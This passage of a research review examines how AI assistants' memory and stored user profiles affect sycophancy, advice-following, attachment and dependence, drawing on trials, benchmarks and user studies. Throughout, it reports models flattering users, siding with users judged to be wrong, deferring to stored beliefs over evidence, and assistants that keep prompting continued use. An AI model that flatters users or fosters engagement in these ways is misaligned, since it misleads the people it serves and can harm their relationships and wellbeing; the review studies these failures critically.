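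But the conversations with humans account for most of the gap. By the paper's counts, about 68% of the people in the AI group had asked for AI at the start, so the share preferring it rose by only two or three points after a short talk with AI. In the human group, that share fell from about 62% to 45.5% after a short talk with a stranger. This suggests that good experiences with people can shift preferences at least as easily as good experiences with AI, which matters for an assistant that might encourage users to contact a friend.

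### Flattery and quarrels

Validation is easier to interpret when researchers control it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing that validation is common. The 11 leading models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 online forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

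Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read one reply that endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a critical model. Nobody had more than one conversation, so there was no earlier conversation for a memory to draw on.

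The sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. On a seven-point scale, willingness fell by 1.45 points (28%) and 1.03 points (21%) in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 points (10%) in the real ones. The result from the real disputes is the best guide to ordinary use, because those participants knew the other person and had their own view of what had happened. They also became about a point more convinced that they were right. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return to the model for similar questions.

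One of the experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, but this made no detectable difference to people's willingness to make amends or to return. The result helps to interpret the British trial of relationship-seeking, where the setting that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. At least for judgments about a quarrel, the harm seems to come from agreement rather than warmth. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure attachment, which warmth could still drive.

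The paper's title overstates its evidence in one respect. Wanting to use a model again after one conversation isn't dependence, since people say they want to return to any service they liked.

A bigger problem is that the flattering model was compared with a critical one that told people they were wrong, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral model, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

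Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral model did. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologize, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Still, the result makes it more likely that much of the earlier effect came from the critical model.

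### Three weeks of flattery

The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and included 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group without AI. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal issue with it 12 times. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that flattery could do harm. They erased the chat history after every conversation, so the models had no memory of earlier ones.

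Users of the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral model (d = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral model did. They were still more inclined to ask close friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller than among users of the neutral model (d = 0.19).

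Both effects are small, and the one on social satisfaction is less secure because the researchers preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, flattery affected only the preference for asking AI or people. It made no clear difference to feeling understood by other people, to intellectual humility, or to how favorably people compared themselves with the average person.

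Comparing with the group without AI can't show whether flattery lowered social satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it, because that group filled in surveys only at the start and end, and the questions about social satisfaction were in the surveys during the trial. Thinking through a problem from several sides, as the neutral model encouraged, quite possibly helped people get on better with others.

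Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Users of the neutral model felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic model. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the gap partly reflects how well users feel other people understand them, which is very close to how satisfying they find spending time with those people. The two ratings would probably move together whatever the cause. An experiment with 592 people supports the idea better. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants expected that it would take a friend, partner or relative slightly more effort to understand them (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d =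 0.26).

Letting users choose a style probably won't solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three models without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A memory of how users like to be answered could therefore easily record a preference for agreement.

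### Advice from a model that knows the user

One trial gave the model something close to a memory. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. For a random half of those discussing problems, the model was given a profile of the user with demographic details and answers to questionnaires and to questions about the problem. The profile didn't include earlier conversations, since there were none.

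Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The profile raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People didn't seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

Following the advice didn't make people better off than the hobby group, at least on a combined score for mood, symptoms and wellbeing. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off, by .09 points, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up (.02 points worse, with an interval from .07 worse to .04 better). Those whose model had the profile ended up .05 points better off than those whose model didn't, but no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues reasonably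 suggest that the profile offset a small harm from dwelling on problems. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

Wellbeing after three weeks is also an imprecise measure of how good advice is. The user with a job interview in ten days might follow good advice and get the job without feeling any happier yet, or follow bad advice and feel fine. The trial shows that a model with a profile can influence what people do, or at least what they say they did, but it doesn't show whether the model helps them reach their goals.

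In the Google DeepMind trial, by contrast, a survey profile initially made people less willing to act on the assistant's advice, perhaps because of the assistant's instructions. Timing may also matter, since the DeepMind researchers asked about willingness right after the conversation, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what people had done. Knowing more about a user may therefore not always make advice more persuasive.

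### How memory might change these effects

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the consequences if memory makes a model more agreeable. If memory moved a model halfway from the neutral version to the sycophantic one, and the effects shrank in proportion, social satisfaction would be about 0.1 points lower after three weeks (d = 0.10). By a common rule of thumb, a trial would need around 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference that small reliably. Both trials that switched memory on and off were smaller, so they could easily have missed such an effect even if they had measured it.

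None of these trials randomized how much people used an assistant, so there is no comparable estimate of the effect of bringing people back more often. The correlation between heavy use and dependence can't supply that estimate, because it may arise from lonely people talking to chatbots more. If so, an assistant that persuaded contented people to use it more might do them no harm.

Memory could also make conversations more personal. People in the DeepMind trial disclosed somewhat more when the assistant remembered them, and in the month-long ChatGPT trial, personal conversations seemed to shift preferences toward AI. But combining these results would be speculative, because the ChatGPT trial assigned people a personal topic every day, a much bigger change than a few extra disclosures.

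Ibrahim and colleagues also raise the possibility that an assistant with a good memory could make people feel understood without flattering them, and so compete with friends in the same way. The British trial is evidence against a strong version of this idea, because memory had little or no effect on how well understood its participants felt. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, that feeling grew over three weeks even though the models kept no memory between conversations. A company that saw the same growth after adding memory to its assistant might well credit the memory, even though repeated conversations alone could have produced it.

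Memory could also counteract flattery. A model with a record of only one quarrel has just the user's side of it, but a model with notes on the last three might point out that the user regretted each time not having called sooner. None of these experiments tested this, because each either was limited to a single conversation or made no deliberate use of earlier ones.

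## How stored profiles change a model's replies

In the trials with people, participants mostly rated how they felt about an assistant, so the results are weak evidence of whether its replies got better or worse once it had stored information about them. Researchers can test this without participants by asking the model the same question with and without stored information about the user in its input, then comparing the answers. Because the model keeps nothing between runs, they can repeat the comparison thousands of times.

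In most of these tests, stored information makes models wrongly agree with users more often. The effect ranges from almost nothing to very large, depending on the model, how the memory system writes its notes, and the instructions for using them.

### Agreement with and without a profile

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of context using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students sent a chatbot their usual AI queries, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

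The researchers counted a reply as agreement sycophancy if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. The table shows how often this happened without context, and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With full conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
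| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, then, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies that found no fault with the user rose from 30% to about 75%. (Strictly, the 45 points are the estimate for students who were neither men nor liberals, but the differences between groups were not significant.)

Random AI-generated conversations with no personal details also raised agreement, by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, so some of the increase can come from a long input alone rather than from knowing the user. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the profile's contents. GPT 5.1's result shows that a profile doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

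The study separately measured perspective sycophancy, the mirroring of a user's views. Students rated how closely two models' explanations of ten political topics matched their own politics. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it could infer nothing. A model apparently needs some information about a user to mirror their views, but can excuse their behavior without much.

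Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the matter is uncertain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) test for inappropriate agreement, which they define as endorsing something that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from a model talking to a particular invented user. They tested 14 models, placing different texts before each message.

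| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's conversations | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then 32,000 tokens on math, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens on math, science and coding | −1.45 |

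The models agreed inappropriately with about 22% of the messages on average when no text was added, and with about 29% when they were given the user's profile. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). Another user's profile had very little effect, which suggests that the fit between profile and message matters. Personal conversations had some effect even when they came from a different user, so models may become more agreeable after any personal conversation.

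The profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) came between it and the message. The distance may weaken its influence, or a long conversation with the same user may make the profile redundant. This is only slightly reassuring, because a product that loads the profile at the start of every new chat places it close to the user's first messages, where it has the most effect.

How users express themselves seems to matter more than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it.

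### When memory overrides evidence

Memory-induced sycophancy occurs when a model follows a user's stored belief, preference or past statement even though the task calls for evidence or the user now needs something else. It can happen without the user repeating the belief. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks neutrally whether the Great Wall is visible from space. A stored note that the user was taught at school that it is visible may make the model more likely to say yes.

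MemSyco-Bench has 1,550 items. Some test whether a model can avoid using a memory to settle a factual question, applying it to the wrong situation, or favoring it over better evidence. Others test whether the model can use a valid preference and recognize when a newer one has replaced it. On the factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56% to 63% of the time with it, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. The share of answers that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 19% without memory to between 32% and 43% with it.

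Better search would fix only some of these errors. In three of the memory systems, tested with the small model Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of all errors occurred after the system had found the relevant information. When a user had changed their mind, one system, A-Mem, found both the old and the new preference in almost 99% of cases, but Qwen3-8B then answered correctly only 24% of the time. The stronger DeepSeek model, using the same system, answered correctly 73% of the time. These failures matter for agreement on goals because people often revise their goals.

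Even accurate memories can make a model's answers worse, so deleting false ones wouldn't be enough. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested models with only accurate and relevant memories, and accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. About a fifth of the previously correct answers became wrong, and every one of them changed in the direction of the memory. In the paper's example, the user is a cardiologist. A model can reasonably use technical language when explaining a new guideline to this user, but it shouldn't defer to the user's expertise and endorse their preferred treatment when the patient's test results favor another.

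*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% for memory-induced sycophancy across 18 models. This does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the study used a search program to find the combinations of memories and questions most likely to make models fail, and counted an item as a failure if any one of three replies was bad. The figure does show that a determined tester can find weaknesses in nearly every model. Even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the items.

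### How a note can lose a correction

A model can do worse with a short note about a conversation than with the conversation itself. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception to an assistant. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it.

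The differences were largest on 200 two-choice moral questions where people broadly agree on the right answer. Without any context, GPT-5.2 answered about 190 correctly. Given the whole conversation, it switched to the user's wrong answer on about 11 of those. Given notes from the memory system Mem0, it switched on about 78. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where the share of switched answers rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

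Mem0's notes mainly recorded what the user had said and left out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, 44% of correct answers switched when the assistant had supported the misconception, and 42% switched when the assistant had criticized it. Another system, Zep, apparently kept some of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 25% to 16% when the assistant had criticized the misconception. If the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 7%, presumably because the notes then included the user's change of mind.

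The researchers also separated the effect of the notes from the effect of the prompt that introduced them, and found that both did harm but the notes did more. With the whole conversation and a minimal prompt, the model switched on 12.6% of the moral questions. A prompt that presented the same conversation as memories raised this to 21.4%. When extracted notes replaced the conversation, the rate was 27.7% with the minimal prompt and 31.2% with the memory prompt.

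Notes can also correct a model. On moral questions where the user was right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, Mem0's notes led it to the right answer 87% of the time. The model seems to follow the notes whether the user is right or wrong, so its accuracy depends heavily on the user's.

Suppose the user with a job interview in ten days says on Monday that they freeze in interviews because they don't know their answers well enough, and that they plan to memorize them word for word. The assistant objects that a memorized answer may not work if the interviewer phrases the question differently, and suggests practicing from three short prompts instead. The user says they'll think about it and closes the chat. A memory system that reads only the user's messages could go wrong here by saving only that the user prepares for interviews by memorizing full answers, with no record of the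 assistant's objection.

On Thursday, the user asks for help with the question about the gaps in their résumé. Without the note, the model might suggest answering it aloud in several different ways. Because the note records that this user prepares with scripts, the model instead offers to write a full one to memorize. The user hasn't asked for agreement, and nothing in the model's input shows that the assistant had objected to scripts. One more sentence in the note could have recorded that the assistant advised against them, why, and that the user hadn't decided.

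### What happens to the alliance

Agreement on tasks is useful when the helper contributes some judgment about what will work. In the interview example, the assistant repeats the user's own plan, which doesn't address the freezing. It also can't return to an unresolved disagreement because it has lost the record of it, and working through disagreements may be part of what makes an alliance useful. The score for task agreement could still stay high, since the plan is the user's own.

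The user's bond with the assistant could easily grow at the same time. The assistant has remembered how the user likes to prepare and has endorsed it, and in the experiments on flattery, people tended to feel best understood by the model that agreed with them. Developers who train a model to be warm may also make it agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an automated grader that rewarded supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 6 percentage points more often than a version trained on the opposite values. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but the grader's criteria for supportiveness included validating users' views.

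This is a prediction about people, so tests on models can't confirm it. The students in Jain and colleagues' study never saw the advice on personal conflicts, and the users in most of the other tests were invented. A real user might notice the missing objection, argue with the script, or ignore it. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, memory didn't clearly make people accept more bad suggestions, though little was at stake.

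The tests also can't show how often the problem arises in everyday use, because researchers choose questions where memory is likely to mislead. An increase of 7 points on messages written to draw out agreement could be much smaller across ordinary requests, such as those for recipes and emails. But an assistant can use the same misleading note in many conversations, so even an uncommon error could affect the same person repeatedly.

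### Memory where it is irrelevant

A model can also spoil a reply by mentioning a stored fact where it isn't relevant. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call the broader problem over-personalization, which includes irrelevant personal references, sycophancy, and repetition of the same details across different questions. One of their examples is a user who likes cooking and asks about the difference between the web protocols HTTP and HTTPS, which a good answer would explain without mentioning cooking.

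A 1,700-item test scores models from 0 to 100, where higher is better. GPT-4o-mini scored 83 without memory and between 40 and 56 with memory, depending on which of four memory systems it used. Across all the models, memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, and the more elaborate systems tended to do worse. The systems often retrieved memories that had little to do with the question. The models then placed more than twice as much attention on the memories as on the question. Attention reflects how strongly each part of the input influences the model's calculation.

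The comparison is somewhat biased against memory, since a model that knows nothing about a user can hardly bring up irrelevant facts about them. Repetition also accounts for more than half of the items, and some similarity is natural when an assistant tailors several answers to the same person. But the same weakness appears in other tests. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that models were 40% to 90% less accurate than people at judging whether and how to use a remembered preference. In PersistBench, memories from one area of life distorted the median model's answers about another in 53% of the items, although the figure for GPT-5.2 was only 4%.

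With over-personalization, the interview user might ask about train times and get advice about nerves. One such reply is only annoying, but frequent ones could distract from the task and make the user less willing to give the assistant information it needs.

### Memory in emotional conversations

Memory helps in emotional conversations. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared models with and without a user's history in long-term emotional support. The history clearly improved recall and personalization. It improved the quality of emotional support less, probably because general supportive techniques work without knowing much about someone. Leaving memory out also has risks, because some models without the history invented past experiences for the user.

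Remembering a crisis doesn't guarantee good support afterward. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 real people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 conversations each. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The assistant had a memory modeled on those of commercial products. It responded in ways that clinicians considered clearly unhelpful in under 2% of the conversations assessed, but it often left out support they expected.

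Depending on the type of crisis, the assistant left out something expected in 59% to 83% of the assessed conversations where the user never returned to the crisis, and in 31% to 67% of those where the user brought it up again. Most often, it failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps, which are parts of an alliance that memory ought to make easier.

The assistant also sometimes gave advice before the user was ready for it. This happened with about 7% of its advice in conversations about the crisis, compared with 2% in calmer parts of the same simulations, and was most common when the user's recovery had stalled. Every simulation used memory, so the study can't show whether an assistant without it would have done better or worse. It does show that storing the right facts isn't enough to make a model act on them. Min and colleagues also cite evidence that extra context can bias how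 models interpret users' emotions according to their demographic background, the subject of *The Personalization Trap* (2025).

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give the model less memory, but this also removes memories it needs. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) found in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* that removing all memories produced the least sycophancy. But without memories, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored only 13.5% on MemSyco-Bench, which includes tasks that require memory. It scored 44.0% when another model decided whether to keep, reword or drop each memory. Even with this filter, the models usually sided with the user's memory when it conflicted with the evidence.

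Other remedies involve similar tradeoffs.

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only memories very similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate (Xiang and colleagues) | Accuracy where memory and evidence conflict rose by up to 31.6 points | Accuracy on tasks needing personalization fell by 13 to 21 points |
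| Filter or compress memories after retrieval (Hu and colleagues) | Over-personalization scores improved by up to 20% | Scores on a separate memory test fell by up to 8.5% |
| Replace extracted notes with summaries of both sides of the conversation (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8% | None found; recall rose from 73.6% to 75.7% |

Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points in tests by Xiang and colleagues. The question gives the model no new evidence, and it seems to have reinforced answers that memory had distorted. Ning and colleagues propose a more specific check, in which the model first works out when each memory could mislead and what it can legitimately support, and then answers. They report that this makes memory use more reliable across three sets of tests.

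The summaries are the most promising remedy in the table because they keep the assistant's objections and still help the model remember the user. They also show that much of the sycophancy comes from how current systems write their notes, which developers can change. But Bensal and colleagues had no way to update old summaries, so contradictions would build up over months of use.

They also relabeled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would save them. This halved sycophancy on the moral questions, but the notes often attributed the assistant's objections to the user. In the interview example, the note might record that the user both favors and distrusts scripts. That would misrepresent the user, although it might stop the model from writing another script.

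## What is seen among people who use assistants with memory

People use assistants with memory for months, on their own problems, and without being paid to return. Experiments leave out much of this, but company records and interviews capture some of it. They show strong attachment in a small share of conversations, and some users who work hard to preserve a shared history with an AI. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to memory, because people choose how much to use an assistant and whether to let it remember them.

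### How common attachment and dependence are

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an early large study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as affectionate language or requests for support. It focused on voice users and compared a random sample of them with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

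The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend or found talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face. Power users were slightly more likely to do so, and they also reported slightly more distress when the model's voice or personality changed. The survey reached only people who used ChatGPT's website and chose to respond, and the voice mode had at first been available only on phones. The figures date from late 2024, before ChatGPT began drawing on past chats automatically, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

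Anthropic published newer figures in *Who's in Charge?*, based on about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The paper mainly concerns conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but it also rates attachment and reliance.

| Severity | Attachment | Reliance or dependency | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A pleasant tie that the user's self-worth doesn't depend on | Habitual checking, or some discomfort without AI | About 1 in 150 for each |
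| Moderate | A strong tie that substitutes for a relationship | Trouble functioning, and distress when AI is unavailable | About 1 in 450 to 500 for each |
| Severe | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI | The user can't get through the day without AI | 1 in 1,200 for attachment, 1 in 2,500 for reliance |

By the definition at the start of this report, the mild level of reliance would not count as dependence, but the severe level very likely would.

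These rates are shares of conversations, and the share of people could be much lower or much higher. If severely attached users have ten times as many conversations as the average user and show the attachment in every one, about 1 user in 12,000 is severely attached. If they have an average number of conversations and show it in one out of 50, the figure is 1 in 24. Because of privacy restrictions, the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell which figure is closer to the truth, whether anyone's attachment grew over time, or whether it displaced anything in that person's life.

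The denominator also includes many conversations about programming. Software development came up in about 40% of them all, so attachment is presumably more common among people who talk to Claude about their lives than in the whole sample. The classifier is also only roughly accurate. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Moderate cases are two to five times as common as severe ones, so even occasional errors of this kind could noticeably inflate the severe figures.

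Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether any of this is bad for them. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users had acted on the advice and regretted it. Conversations with this potential became more common in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

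### Why people keep coming back

Some reasons for heavy reliance lie outside the assistant. In the Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance, most users had some support from other people, but with gaps, and about a quarter seemed to have almost none.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from 18 people in the United States who used general assistants for emotional support at least once a week. The researchers interviewed all 18 at the start of the six-month study. Eight kept a diary for four weeks, and smaller numbers took part in focus groups and final interviews.

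Most participants started with work, school assignments or planning and drifted toward more personal matters, often without noticing. One realized this only when they wondered why a conversation had been so upsetting. The user with a job interview in ten days could easily do the same, first rehearsing answers, then talking about their dread of the interview, and later about other things they dread.

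Participants found it hard to leave the assistant partly because they had few alternatives. One couldn't afford a $200 therapy session, or even the reduced rate an online service had offered. Others had lost both their therapist and their friends when they moved for work or study. Several had friends but didn't want to be the one who always has problems. Participants knew about flattery, dependence and the risks to their privacy, but they stayed because the assistant was cheap, available at once and didn't judge them.

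The assistants were also hard to stop using. Participants complained that replies kept ending with another question. When one told the assistant to stop, it sent another reply saying it wouldn't bother them any more. Another, who had been using a chatbot for hours at a time, described "a little bit of withdrawal" after cutting back, which is much closer to dependence than ordinary heavy use is.

Vecchione and colleagues conclude that attachment is a predictable result of products built to keep people engaged. The interviews are good evidence that some users become attached, but much weaker evidence that the design is the cause. Everyone in the study already relied on an assistant for support, and the study had no comparison group using a less engaging one. It also didn't isolate the effect of memory. People who had tried an assistant for comfort and lost interest weren't eligible, and they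 might have described the same features differently.

For most participants, however, the assistant filled gaps that other people left, such as the hours when a therapist was unavailable. Someone who talks to an assistant at night because their therapist is asleep hasn't replaced the therapist, but their chat log could look just like that of someone who has.

### Keeping a shared past

Some users don't leave remembering to the company. *Who's in Charge?* describes a group of severely attached users who wrote long instructions or "memory files" for Claude. These recorded the AI partner's name, anniversary dates and the couple's history, so that the relationship could carry on in the next conversation. (A language model wrote this description from many conversations, and the researchers warn that such summaries aren't always faithful.)

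Teenagers who use companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship, romance or roleplay, do much the same work. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) collected 895,600 Reddit posts and used keywords and a language model to select relevant ones probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. This left 17,053 excerpts from 3,930 posts, many of them about Character.AI.

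The paper's title lists what the researchers think makes a chatbot feel like a companion: responding to what the user has just said, sharing a past with the user, and seeming to be somebody. The company controls that shared past. One user thought they had only hidden a conversation, then found most of their older chats gone. Another had turned off chat history but suspected the company was keeping the data anyway. So users couldn't rely on the company to keep or delete their chats as they wished.

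Some responded by writing biographies for their characters, saving prompts and copying old conversations into new accounts. One built a replacement for the whole platform because they couldn't stand waiting for access to return. The copies didn't always satisfy them. One user thought a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion.

Memory failures created similar work. One user kept reminding a character of things they had been through together, and it kept forgetting them. Forgetting might weaken attachment by breaking the illusion of a relationship, but the work of reminding might strengthen it, since people often value what they have put effort into. The posts include people who persisted, but anyone who simply deleted the app had less reason to write about it.

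About 15% of the posts concerned platform problems such as updates, subscriptions and lost data. This figure can't be used to estimate how many teenagers have such problems, because the keyword search favored posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with attempts to quit. The researchers also inferred the writers' ages from the text. Companion products encourage a relationship in ways that a general assistant may not, so the same memory might matter less in an assistant that people mostly use for homework.

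The same posts describe benefits. One user said practicing romantic conversations gave them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried different pronouns with a chatbot because it was less awkward than with a person, and came to understand their gender better.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A company can also replace the model while keeping the stored history. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, an older model that was warmer and more flattering. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026.

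More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and Small (2026) cites a BBC report of a woman in tears over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day.

Neither number measures attachment. At ChatGPT's scale, 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, and it understates the model's appeal because only paying users could choose it after August. But many of those who chose it may have liked it for brainstorming, and people can sign a petition for the same reason. Nobody seems to have measured how many users grieved, or for how long.

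Reactions to a model's replacement help separate the effects of memory and manner, because replacing the model doesn't require deleting ChatGPT's notes about a user. Namvarpour and colleagues describe users who felt that a companion had changed even when their account and conversation history were intact. One missed its familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Another described the character as dead after an update. For these users, the stored facts evidently weren't enough to preserve what they were attached to. This fits the British trial, in which a friendly manner increased attachment much more than memory did.

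Memory may still matter a lot once someone is attached. One of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had spent months building a romantic companion. He felt that OpenAI had "lobotomized" her when it changed GPT-4o, and when he tried to move her to another platform, he got "a xerox of a Xerox". He had lost both her manner and their accumulated history, and couldn't restore one without the other. Trials that add memory for a few weeks test whether it creates attachment, but we learn very little from them about what happens when a company takes memory away after a year.

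### Being remembered by a support agent

The best evidence of what people like about being remembered comes from PAIR, an agent that helps people handle everyday emotions. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had 19 people use the agent for 14 days. In each of the 1,093 completed sessions, a participant described an event, rated their feelings, had a short conversation that ended in a suggestion, and rated their feelings again.

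*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the same deployment, describes the agent's memory. Each evening, a small model condensed what PAIR had learned into a note of at most 150 words. The note covered recurring concerns, the user's two latest corrections, the results of earlier advice, and a line about each of the previous four days. Because it tracked whether advice had worked, this memory was better suited to agreement on tasks than those in the two large randomized trials.

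Participants rated PAIR's helpfulness at 4.94 out of 7 in the first week and 5.14 in the second. Ratings of its warmth, of how well it understood them, and of their willingness to act on its suggestions showed no reliable trend. In interviews, people said they liked it when PAIR connected something new with something they had mentioned before. One had started going to a café after work, and PAIR remembered this and called it "a very good change". When the researchers asked about earlier suggestions, people said in 24 of 44 answers that they had tried one with a good result, and in eight that they had not tried it.

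Twelve of the 19 users also reported that PAIR forgot things, and six said it mixed up times or contexts. For example, it treated an event from three days earlier as current and assumed that things one person did occasionally were regular habits. Six people noticed that PAIR had incorporated their feedback, but nine found that their corrections didn't last or eventually stopped making them.

Some of these failures come from how the memory worked. PAIR updated its note only in the evening, which probably explains why one participant who came back later the same day had to "list it all over again". The note also held only two corrections, so a third would presumably push out the first. These ordinary engineering choices affect the alliance. A correction is a small disagreement about what the problem is or what would help, and a user who has to repeat it may conclude that disagreeing is pointless.

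The rise in helpfulness is encouraging, but without a comparison group it can't be attributed to memory. Nine participants described learning how to talk to PAIR, and one couldn't tell whether PAIR or they themselves had improved. Ratings can also rise through familiarity alone, as ratings of closeness did in the Google DeepMind trial. PAIR's estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant people felt didn't become reliably more accurate over the two weeks, but participants tended to agree that it had got to know them better (5.37 out of 7).

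The changes in mood need the same caution. People rated their mood about half a point higher on a nine-point scale after a conversation than before it. Their mood rose 1.3 points when they started out feeling bad and fell very slightly when they started out feeling good. Roughly the same pattern would appear if moods simply drifted back toward normal while people wrote about their day. Five of the 24 people who signed up had withdrawn, and the researchers paid participants up to $80, so the ratings come from people who had a reason to continue.

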